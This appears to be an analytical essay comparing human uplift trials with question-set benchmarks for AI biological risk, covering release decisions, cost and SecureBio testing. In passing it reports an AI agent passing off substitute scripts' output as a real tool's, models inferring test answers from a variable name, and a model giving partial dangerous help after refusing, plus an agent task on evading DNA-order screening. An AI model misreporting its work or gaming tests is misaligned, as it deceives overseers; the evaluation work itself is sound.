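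The other explanation is that the trial understates what a model could do for someone who knew how to use it. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have been the quickest way to find out what was wrong. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, argued in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that a trial measures a model's ability and the user's skill together. Other companies may also take months to build tools that make a model more useful, and a trial that starts soon after the model's release will not include them.

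The data only partly support this second explanation. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and neither were those who uploaded more images. If lack of practice with models explained the result, the heaviest users should probably have done better. However, people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit, and cell culture was the task where people needed the models least.

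The trial's conditions may also have led it to understate or overstate what an attacker could do. Active Site paid people by the hour, and a person set on causing harm might work much harder. But participants had an equipped laboratory and every material they needed, and they worked with a harmless virus and a simplified version of the cloning. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without being noticed and then combine the steps, which the trial didn't require.

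Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey made the strongest case for the second reading before the trial's results were published. In *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they argued that the usual safety evaluations underestimate the danger because they are based on the assumption that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge. They pointed to people who had managed difficult technical work without training, such as the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. They also argued that much of what is called tacit knowledge can be put into words, and reported that three 2024 models could guide a user accurately through recovering a live virus.

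Their examples show that an untrained person can succeed, but not how often, because failed attempts mostly leave no record. They also judged the models' guidance as text, but when Active Site later gave novices newer models, only about one in twenty finished a simpler job. The trial partly supports them on tacit knowledge, though. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55.3% of the internet-only group did it without a mentor or a model.

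Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) take up the same point for SecureBio in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. SecureBio has a stake in question sets, but Rodriguez and colleagues' evidence is hard to dismiss because it comes from Active Site's own notebooks.

Both readings are probably right about different models. In mid-2025, a question-set score did overstate how much a model could help a novice, largely because the model gave novices worse advice than it gave on the test. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes they found in the transcripts. If so, that part of the gap has been closing, and the 2025 result shouldn't reassure anyone about a model released a year later. The rest of the gap remains because only 41% of people with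 a workable plan could carry it out, and better advice on planning would not raise that share.

The reanalysis also shows how trials and question sets can work together. The trial transcripts record what real beginners ask, including their bad questions. Once a trial has produced them, researchers can put the same questions to any new model without recruiting anyone. A question set built this way would cost little more to repeat than WMDP, and it would measure how a model handles beginners' questions, which expert-written sets leave out.

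### Novices or experts

Active Site and Los Alamos both recruited beginners, and some critics think this was the wrong group to study. Experts can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, so they will probably benefit from a new model first. If regulators wait until novices succeed in a laboratory, they may recognise the danger long after it has appeared. Two past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher was behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

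The reply is that there are far more novices than experts. A simple formula shows what the disagreement turns on. For any group of people,

added attacks = *N* · *w* · (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

where *N* is the size of the group, *w* is the share who would try, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are their chances of success without and with a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 300 million novices and 200,000 experts, and that the same share of each would try. Novices then outnumber experts by 1,500 to one, which looks decisive. But if a model adds one chance in a million to a novice's prospects, it only has to add 0.15 percentage points to an expert's for the two groups to matter equally.

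The answer therefore depends not only on the size of the groups but on the last term, how much a model adds to a person's chance of success. Nobody has measured that for a complete attack in either group. The Active Site trial gives some reason to think it was very small for novices in 2025, since so few of them completed even the simplified core. Experts already have a better chance of success, which may leave a model less to add. The people who gain most may be between the two groups, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

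Anthropic's written trials suggest that AI helps trained biologists a good deal with written tasks. Anthropic wrote that its later Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It is less clear whether the gain carries over to the laboratory. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab. If working scientists have this problem, inexperience can't fully explain why Active Site's novices had it too.

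A laboratory trial with experts would answer the question better, but METR expects such trials to be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight because it may itself be dangerous. Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do, so a small trial could easily put the best ones in the same group. One remedy is to have each person do two similar tasks in random order, one with a model and one without, and compare that person's two results. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design with their ten non-scientists.

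### Trials with 2026 models

METR notes that four new leading models came out while Active Site was running its trial. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available. Most trials of newer models have used written tasks rather than lab work.

Besides Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, there is one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* from November 2026. Reflection, the company behind Beam, had 20 novices write plans with either Beam or Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The mean scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, and the median was zero for both. The result is reassuring about what beginners can do with Beam, though about ten people per model is a very small sample. Comparing two models also can't show how much either one helps beyond what people could do with the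 internet alone. Reflection's own laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

Active Site has said it will repeat its trial. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of the model group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from bad advice, so 7% may be too low. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters about a much larger effect. If 25% of people with models finished and only 5% of those without, the median forecaster would put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.7%, up from 0.3%.

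## May 2025 to late 2026: what release decisions rested on

By the spring of 2025, leading models outscored virologists on VCT, and no large laboratory trial had results yet. Anthropic and OpenAI still had to decide how to release their next models. Both added strict safeguards against biological misuse and called this a precaution, because they could no longer argue confidently that the models were safe, though they had no proof of danger.

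### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These included classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that Anthropic's models had improved so much on its tests that the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that they would help people with a basic scientific education to develop a weapon.

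VCT was one of those tests. Within a year, Claude's score rose from below the experts' to comfortably above it. But Anthropic wrote that a quiz was not enough, and that it needed tests with real people and an internet-only comparison group. Its trial of written plans was such a test, and people using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the comparison group.

Anthropic also had a small laboratory result from 2024, before any of the laboratory trials described so far. Eight people followed basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. Eight people are too few to establish much, but the result shows why a trial that finds no uplift isn't always reassuring. If beginners do well without a model, one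 of the barriers to misuse is lower than it seemed.

A simple rule shows why losing an argument for safety can be enough to change a decision. A developer should add safeguards if

*p* · *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* is the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, and *C* is what they cost, including the legitimate research they block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 50 times *C*. The developer should then act whenever *p* is above 2%. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a low score on a good test left a 0.2% chance that a model was dangerous, which is below that line. Once nearly all harmless models scored high as well, a high score left the chance at 10%, which is above it. So a question set can change a decision simply because models stop getting low scores on it, even though the high scores prove nothing.

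### ChatGPT agent and the "High" rating

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. OpenAI rates its models against two biological thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it could give novices meaningful help to create known threats. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI rated High for biology.

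OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company's earlier models had already been close to that threshold, and it thought that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

The question sets don't explain the timing very well:

- On SecureBio's virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. Even GPT-4o, from 2024, had beaten the average expert on the version that OpenAI used.
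- On the version of ProtocolQA with written answers, the agent did better than the other models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.
- On a private set about tacit knowledge, it fell short of the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

If OpenAI had waited for the agent to pass all three, it would not have given the rating in July.

People who used the model noticed more of a change. OpenAI had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests, and they rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from other fields, because these people already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could delay even people with some experience by months and cost thousands of dollars.

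SecureBio also tested the agent. On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison is biased against o3. Its virologists also found that the agent could handle background reading, experimental design and protocols in a single exchange, where earlier models had needed several. But when the agent couldn't install a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's.

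OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each result. Still, the clearest improvements were in tasks that needed search, and OpenAI learned about many of them from specialists who tried the model.

### CB-1, CB-2 and a handful of experts

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds much like OpenAI's. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the very rare expertise needed to make a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats several Claude models as having reached CB-1, so the open question for a new model is whether it has reached CB-2.

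Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. It ran some automated tests but relied mostly on specialists who had worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance weak. Outside reviewers who read the public evidence agreed that the model probably falls short, but they were unhappy with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

Their main complaint was about numbers. Some of the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. To see why this matters, suppose that each expert has a probability *q* of noticing a dangerous ability if the model has one. The chance that a panel of *n* experts all miss it is

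(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 30%, three experts would all miss the ability about 34% of the time, and ten would all miss it about 3% of the time, if their chances are independent. Ten people with the same training would probably overlook some of the same things, so variety in the experts' training matters as well as their number.

The reviewers also suspected that one of the automated tests, on designing RNA sequences, underestimated the model. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the model's resources. The gap seems larger at the reviewers' own prices, with a researcher's time costing $300 to $750 and the tokens about $50 at the price of a related Claude model. Equal spending may not be the right standard for comparing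 people with software, but a determined attacker could pay for more than a million tokens, so a test with that limit may underestimate what the model can do.

Anthropic had given outside organisations an early version of the model to examine for other risks, such as acting autonomously, but it disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers wanted an outside check because so much of the case was subjective. SecureBio had set a precedent for this by assessing an earlier Anthropic risk report using non-public information.

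The reviewers also asked for more automated tests. They knew of no new one for CB-2 since May 2026, and they worried that expert grading would become too slow as models improved faster. They wanted both more experts and more automated tests. If Anthropic had been locked in to cheap question sets, one would expect critics to ask for more experts but fewer automated tests. The reviewers' worry about speed also fits the earlier comparison between experts and Arthur's dam sites, since few people can judge a CB-2 question and their time is limited.

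### OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI relies more on question sets. It used the same four sets to decide whether GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, counted as High. All four test troubleshooting or tacit knowledge, and WMDP is not among them. The scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Question set | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
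|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (private) | 80% | 84.1%, refusals counted as correct | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (private) | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four scores were above the threshold each time, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High "precautionarily". It added that laboratory trials might eventually change this.

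How OpenAI handles refusals matters a lot for the third row. Astra's result on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions is equivalent to 38 right, 16 refused and 6 wrong. If *c* is the share it got right and *r* the share it refused, there are three ways to score it:

| Treatment of refusals | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | *c* | 63% |
| Leave them out | *c* / (1 − *r*) | 86% |
| Count them as correct | *c* + *r* | 90% |

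Only the first puts Astra below the threshold. OpenAI uses the third, which is sensible in a test meant to rule out danger, because a refusal may hide a correct answer. But a model can then score higher just by refusing more, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in its results to this.

The thresholds are uncertain too. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked PhD scientists to write down protocols from their own laboratory work and add realistic mistakes, which makes the answers hard to look up. It set the threshold at the 80th percentile of twelve other experts' scores, roughly the third-best score, so a different twelve could easily have produced a different threshold.

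OpenAI thinks that both private sets may be saturated and is considering retiring them. That would leave VCT, where Astra is above the threshold, and ProtocolQA, where it is below, so the rule that now gives a clear majority would give a tie. ProtocolQA is also a problem because its best scores have barely moved. An o3 model with web access got 43% in early 2025, before OpenAI did more to keep models from finding the answers, and GPT-5.6 got 43.5%. Models may lack what the remaining questions require, or the answer key or the grading may be holding the scores down.

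In practice, small changes in these scores no longer affect the High rating much. OpenAI gave that rating to both GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Only the tests for Critical could still produce a score that changes the safeguards, and OpenAI has been rebuilding those tests.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had three such tests, all on designing proteins or DNA, and it retired two of them with Astra. In one, the model had to pick the protein in each group that would bind to a target. OpenAI had not told the model that each group contained exactly one, but some versions worked this out from a variable name in the test's software. In the other, a second AI model graded the designs, so a high score could have meant the model was copying the grader's mistakes.

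The replacement tests use unpublished laboratory measurements. A model might have to predict how small changes affect a human protein, or how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve over several weeks. On the protein test, where a perfect score is 1, Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.30, against a threshold of 0.60. Astra was also below the threshold on the other three tests for the Critical level. Software can score these tests, but people still have to judge what score would be alarming. OpenAI calls the new thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

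OpenAI therefore replaced two tests within months of finding fault with them, apparently without penalty. It has been slower to replace the troubleshooting sets. The contents page of its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published eight weeks after the Astra card, still lists TroubleshootingBench.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes more varied testing for GPT-6.2. OpenAI asked the model to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and an outside company had it carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work. Two leading experts in pandemic science used simple, open-ended prompts to try to get dangerous ideas from a version without safeguards. They reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. OpenAI described both automated tests as exploratory and had not yet set a threshold for the simulation.

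### What SecureBio's testers found

OpenAI has given SecureBio access to its recent models before releasing them. SecureBio runs its own question sets, including VCT, but also gives the models longer tasks to carry out as agents, measures what they refuse, and has its scientists talk to them.

These conversations can uncover problems that a score would hide. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours with early versions of GPT-5.5. They found that the model sometimes declined a request but then gave away part of the answer. In one agent task, it refused every time, but many of the "alternatives" it suggested met much of the original dangerous goal. SecureBio reported that the model sometimes earned points on a task after refusing it, so counting only refusals would have made it seem safer than it was.

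GPT-5.6 Sol set records on three of SecureBio's four question sets, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. After its limited release, the model answered 99% of harmless requests but refused only 66% of a set of high-risk ones, compared with more than 90% for the best models. SecureBio concluded overall, as OpenAI summarised it, that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that the model's own judgement was limited. That conclusion is more useful than a score because it identifies who would benefit.

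SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case here of a test result changing a model before release. SecureBio gave the model a task in which an agent tries to evade the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier models had refused every time, even with OpenAI's external filters switched off. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of the time. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

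Ordinary users would probably not have noticed the fault, because the versions with OpenAI's full safeguards blocked the task throughout. It would have mattered if someone had bypassed the filters, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. The fault did not show up in the question-set results. The model scored about 61% on VCT, about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and did worse than its predecessor on two of the other sets.

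The dates help to explain why large trials rarely influence a release:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | It reports its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

The whole process took 22 days. The laboratory work alone took Active Site's participants eight weeks. On a 22-day schedule, a developer can use automated tests and a few days of experts' time, but it can't run a laboratory trial of the model it is about to release. It would have to test an earlier version and argue that the result still applies, or delay the release. Deadlines could therefore keep trials out of release decisions even if trials cost nothing.

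### ABC-Bench and the laboratory robot

An earlier version of the DNA-screening task is in ABC-Bench, a set of three tasks for AI agents that SecureBio developed and major AI companies use. The other two tasks are designing pieces of DNA that will fit together and writing code for a laboratory robot that joins such pieces. Software checks the results, so testing a new model is inexpensive.

For a human comparison in *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) hired biologists who could program and gave them up to five hours per task, without AI help. The biologists averaged 0.33 out of 1 on designing DNA, 0.22 on getting past screening and 0.20 on the robot task. Liu and colleagues reported that all eight models they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. That can't quite be right for the screening task, because three of the models refused every attempt at it.

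The experts may also have been at a disadvantage. They spent 175 hours on 34 scored attempts, or about five hours per attempt, which was the limit, so many of them probably ran out of time. They earned $200 per task, about $40 an hour, which may not attract the best computational biologists. The models' lead is large enough that a stronger group might not close it, but "better than the median expert" here means better than experts working under a time limit.

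Liu and colleagues then checked whether success on a computer carried over to a laboratory, which WMDP's creators had not done. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial DNA-assembly kit and photographs of a real robot. A human assistant ran the code the model wrote and sent back any error messages until the code worked. The robot then assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments.

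Three successes are encouraging but not conclusive, because a method that worked only 40% of the time would still succeed three times in a row in about one case in 16. The assistant also supplied the materials and told the model where everything was. Still, the model did better with the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this was because the assistant kept sending back errors, whereas in the simulation the model didn't always check its own work. For the novices in Active Site's trial, however, models helped less in the laboratory than their high scores on computer-based tests had suggested. Scores can therefore be too low or too high, partly because of how much feedback a model gets.

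The robot may also weaken the argument that a lack of manual skill protects against misuse. Many of Active Site's novices had a workable plan for cloning but failed to carry it out. A robot could do some of that work for them, although people still had to set up the experiment and grow the bacteria used to check the DNA. ABC-Bench covers only a few steps, so it can't show how much difference this would make to a whole project.

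### Where WMDP still counts

Recent release decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have depended on WMDP. Some other companies have kept using it longer. xAI names it in its safety framework, and Grok 4.5 has a listed score of 90.9% on the biology questions, or about 88% after correcting for guessing. Like GPT-4's 82% in 2024, a score this high can't rule out danger, and it adds little evidence that a model is dangerous.

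Reporting the score takes xAI almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of lock-in on its own. Amazon is a more likely case of lock-in because it used Nova Premier's WMDP scores to compare the model with its rivals. A company that relies on such a comparison would be at a disadvantage if it dropped WMDP while its competitors kept it, and lock-in requires that kind of disadvantage. But Amazon also used outside specialists, so it did not rely on the comparison alone.

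Anthropic and OpenAI could respond to uncertain evidence by adding filters to models that run on their own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out such filters and can often train away its refusals. For developers of open-weight models, the cautious choice may be to withhold the model or to remove dangerous material from its training data. This makes *C* in the rule above much larger, so these developers have to be more confident that a model is dangerous before they act. It also gives them a reason to favor comparisons with models that are already available, since those can support a release without showing that the new model is safe.

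Meta made this kind of comparison for CWM, its open-weight coding model, while Reflection combined question sets with a written trial for Beam. Less information is available on the Chinese developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about biological testing by June 2025, so the idea of lock-in to a particular test hardly applies to them. Outsiders can fill some of the gap because they can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. Liu and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and neither model refused many of the tasks.

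### Which developers look locked in

Anthropic fits the prediction worst. Its decision about Mythos 5.1 depended mainly on experts, and its critics thought it had too few repeatable tests.

Path dependence partly explains OpenAI's practice. OpenAI still uses four question sets to justify the High rating, including two that it suspects no longer work, so it is doing more than reporting old scores out of habit. The two suspect sets are private, so other companies can't report scores on them, and keeping them doesn't help OpenAI compare its models with competitors'. Keeping them does let OpenAI compare new models with its own earlier ones and avoid having to explain a new rule. OpenAI could give up these advantages without waiting for anyone else, so this is inertia and not lock-in in the strict sense.

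Path dependence best explains the case of a developer that defends a release mainly by showing that its model scores about the same as its rivals' models on a published question set. Amazon and Meta both make this argument in their reports, and xAI has the scores to do the same. Even these companies might be choosing question sets because they are cheap. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether any of them would pay for a better test if its competitors did too.

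## Whether question sets displaced costlier tests

A question set could reduce the number of trials in four ways. It could use up money that would have paid for a trial, or occupy the skilled staff who would have run one. It could distract the people who decide on a release, so that nobody asks for a trial. Or it could give a reassuring score that makes a trial seem unnecessary. There is little evidence that question sets took money from trials. Reassuring scores probably delayed trials, though some of that delay was sensible.

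### Money

In his post for METR, Luca Righetti gives the cost of Active Site's large laboratory trial as $1.9 million. He estimates that VCT cost $0.4 million to build and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. By these figures, the trial cost less than LAB-Bench, one of the best-known question sets.

The question sets are also unlikely to have taken money from the trial. WMDP cost a little over $200,000. If nobody had built WMDP or VCT, the savings would have paid for less than a third of the trial. LAB-Bench cost much more, but FutureHouse built it to measure how useful models are to researchers and probably wouldn't have spent the money on a biosecurity trial instead.

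The bigger difference is in what it costs to test each model. If a test costs *F* to set up and *c* to run on each model, and it stays useful for *n* models, then

cost per model = *F*/*n* + *c*

Righetti points out that a question set may not stay useful for long. If its main value is showing that models do worse than experts, it loses most of that value when the models overtake them, which often happens within months.

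The table below combines his totals with some invented numbers. Suppose each run of a question set costs $1,000, and developers release 20 models worth testing a year, or five every three months. Suppose also that $1.1 million of the trial's cost was fixed and each of its two groups of participants cost another $0.4 million.

| Test | Models covered | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| VCT, useful for a year | 20 | $21,000 |
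| VCT, useful for three months | 5 | $81,000 |
| LAB-Bench, useful for a year | 20 | $146,000 |
| LAB-Bench, useful for three months | 5 | $581,000 |
| Trial, one group sharing ten models | 10 | $190,000 |
| Trial, a separate group for each of ten models | 10 | $550,000 |

Active Site's participants shared the models, as in the fifth row. Righetti writes that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model for participants to use is easy. But sharing gives one result for all the models together. A developer that wants to know how much its own model helps needs a separate group of participants, which is why the figure in the last row is so much higher.

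On these numbers, trials are not much more expensive than question sets for the field as a whole, especially if question sets go out of date quickly. But an individual developer can run someone else's question set for about $1,000, while it might have to pay for a whole trial itself. Cost could therefore push each developer towards question sets even if the industry could easily afford both.

Righetti suggests that companies could pool their money or that government institutes could run the trials. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has already done some of this, and Hong and colleagues list it as a funder of the Active Site trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum's AI Safety Fund also paid for VCT, so at least one important funder did not treat the two kinds of test as alternatives.

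### Staff and release dates

Righetti thinks that a shortage of talent held trials back more than cost did, and that people good at operations are especially scarce. Active Site had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval, recruit 153 participants and keep the laboratory running for eight weeks. The work took four people's full attention for over a year.

Question sets mostly need different people. The virologists who wrote questions for VCT drew on their own experiments, and few of them would otherwise have been recruiting undergraduates or ordering supplies for a trial. The researchers who plan and interpret the tests overlap much more:

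| Researcher | Work on question sets | Work on human studies |
|---|---|---|
| Nathaniel Li | Lead author of the WMDP paper | Co-author of the study by Zhang and colleagues |
| Jasper Götting | Lead author of the VCT paper | Co-author of the same study; helped adjudicate the Active Site trial |
| Anjali Gopal | Co-author of the WMDP paper | Helped with the Active Site trial while at Anthropic |
| Lennart Justen | Compared 27 models on eight biology question sets | Helped adjudicate the Active Site trial |
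| Luca Righetti | Reviewed how developers report question-set results | Senior author of the Active Site trial |

These people evidently didn't think a question set made a human study unnecessary. They also used the question sets as tasks for the participants in one human study and to choose the models in the other. SecureBio planned more work in 2026 on measuring uplift for people who are already highly expert.

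However, the overlap also means that researchers' time was probably scarce. If the same few people work on everything, building a question set leaves them less time for trials. Li might have worked on a human study sooner if he hadn't been working on WMDP in 2024. But that study would have needed other tasks, since neither LAB-Bench nor VCT was available when the WMDP team released its questions.

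Release schedules would have been a problem even with plenty of staff, since four leading models came out during the Active Site trial. Outside testers also get little time with a model before its release. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester was between two and three weeks. A laboratory trial wouldn't fit into that time even if there were no question sets.

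Righetti therefore proposes running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year. Developers would keep using question sets for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust the scores. He adds that this works only if a release is reasonably reversible, which rules out open-weight models.

### Attention

Scores could also displace trials because they are easier to notice. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that dramatic findings about a model's abilities appeal to the press and on social media, and that they also suit developers because a dangerous ability is an impressive one. VCT produced such a finding when o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Active Site's estimate of a modest and uncertain benefit is much harder to put in a headline.

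Leicht's argument is plausible, but it is about AI testing in general, and a trial that found a large effect would also make a good headline. The people who assess models don't seem to have ignored trials. Google used preliminary results from the Active Site trial in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, alongside LAB-Bench and VCT. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google did so because of an "open question on the disconnect between model evaluations and real-world risk". The trial's participants had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google was applying results from one model to a decision about its successor, much as Righetti recommends.

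The Future of Life Institute also gives companies a reason to care about human uplift trials, because it considers them when grading companies' safety practices. In July 2025 it praised Anthropic for running the only trials of biological risk with human participants. That December, it described the lack of such a trial in Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment as a sign of deterioration.

Attention is a better explanation for companies that publish little besides scores. In its report on Grok 4.1, xAI gave results on text-only questions from WMDP and VCT and compared them with other models' results, but did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk level. xAI might not have run a trial even without these question sets, so the report doesn't show that the scores replaced one.

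### When a low score seemed to be enough

Righetti writes that benchmarks used to show "a clear 'no'". As long as models did worse than experts, a developer had little reason to spend a year on a trial, so question sets reduced the number of trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on how reliable the "no" was and how long it would take to organise a trial once benchmarks stopped showing it.

Using question sets to decide which models needed costlier tests was arguably sensible. Doctors often use a cheap test to decide who needs an expensive one, and few would object that healthy people don't get the expensive one. Given the results of the early human studies, a large laboratory trial in 2024 would probably have found little, and it would have taken up the time of people who were hard to replace.

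The reassurance in 2024 was weaker than it looked, because it came partly from a lack of hard enough questions. GPT-4 already outscored the experts on WMDP in March 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro would have outscored the median virologist on VCT if the test had existed then. Hong and colleagues published the first large laboratory trial two years after Gemini 1.5 Pro came out.

Screening also works badly if the expensive test takes a long time to prepare. Suppose a trial takes 18 months from first plan to result, and a question set will stop being reassuring in 12 months. If a sponsor starts planning now, there will be a 6-month gap with neither a reassuring score nor a trial result. If it waits until models pass the question set, the gap will be 18 months. Sponsors couldn't know in advance when models would pass, but models had been improving quickly enough for them to expect it soon.

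Some of the work also didn't require a dangerous model. Active Site's internet-only group showed how far novices get without AI, which Righetti says had been a major point of disagreement. Researchers could have run that half of the trial in 2023 or 2024. They would have learned sooner which steps stop beginners and would have had a trained team ready when the scores rose.

Righetti thinks the trial should have happened earlier. He seems to be right about the preparation and the internet-only group. The case for rushing to measure uplift itself is less clear, since an early result would have applied to models that developers soon replaced.

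A high score can discourage a trial as well. Anthropic and OpenAI added strict safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models were dangerous. After that, a trial that found some uplift would mostly have confirmed a decision they had already made, while one that found none might have let them relax the safeguards, but would have had to be larger than Active Site's to be convincing. If the safeguards are not too burdensome, a company may find it easier to treat a model as dangerous than to test whether it is, though neither company has said that it skipped a trial for this reason.

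### One company in seven, then none in nine

The simplest evidence that question sets displaced costlier tests is that few developers run uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) found an uplift trial at Anthropic and none at the other six companies it assessed.

Of the six companies without a trial, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have used question sets in place of one. The Future of Life Institute also found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale harm. The other four companies, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, had reported very little testing of any kind, so they had not replaced trials with question sets in any meaningful way.

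The 2026 edition covered nine companies and found no trial for any of the models it assessed, down from an already low count a year earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all reported results on VCT or questions from the same source. A reader could easily conclude that question sets had displaced trials.

This is less convincing because both editions mainly cover each company's current flagship model, so a trial drops out of the count when the company releases a new flagship. Anthropic had run two trials for Claude Opus 4.6, one on whether the model could act as a creative biology expert and one on writing virology protocols. It ran none for Opus 4.7, but that model was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already tested in a trial with people. There is less to learn from a trial of a weaker model when a stronger one has already been through a trial.

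Shared trials are also hard to record in a table with one column per company. The 2026 edition mentions the Active Site trial under Google, but the trial also included models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hong and colleagues thank staff at both companies, as well as at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for help with its design or operation. If companies move from small private trials to a large joint one, the number of company trials will fall even though the evidence gets better.

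### OpenAI's change after GPT-4o

OpenAI is the strongest candidate for displacement because it ran human tests and then seems to have stopped. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test in which the company randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI rated the model's biological risk as low.

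The model could have made a difference despite that rating. In his forum post *GPT-4o system card*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a graph in OpenAI's document showed a clear benefit to users, although OpenAI didn't say so in the text. He was also puzzled that novices scored about as well as experts. If he read the graph correctly, the human test had produced a result worth following up.

OpenAI had also given GPT-4o a set of questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, on which it scored 69%. Its later system cards kept this kind of test but not the human one:

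| Model | Main biological tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Experts and novices with and without the model; automated questions |
| o1 | Troubleshooting questions; specialists probing the model |
| o3 | Question sets and other tests, but no human uplift trial |
| GPT-5.5 | Question sets, protein and DNA design tasks, outside testers |

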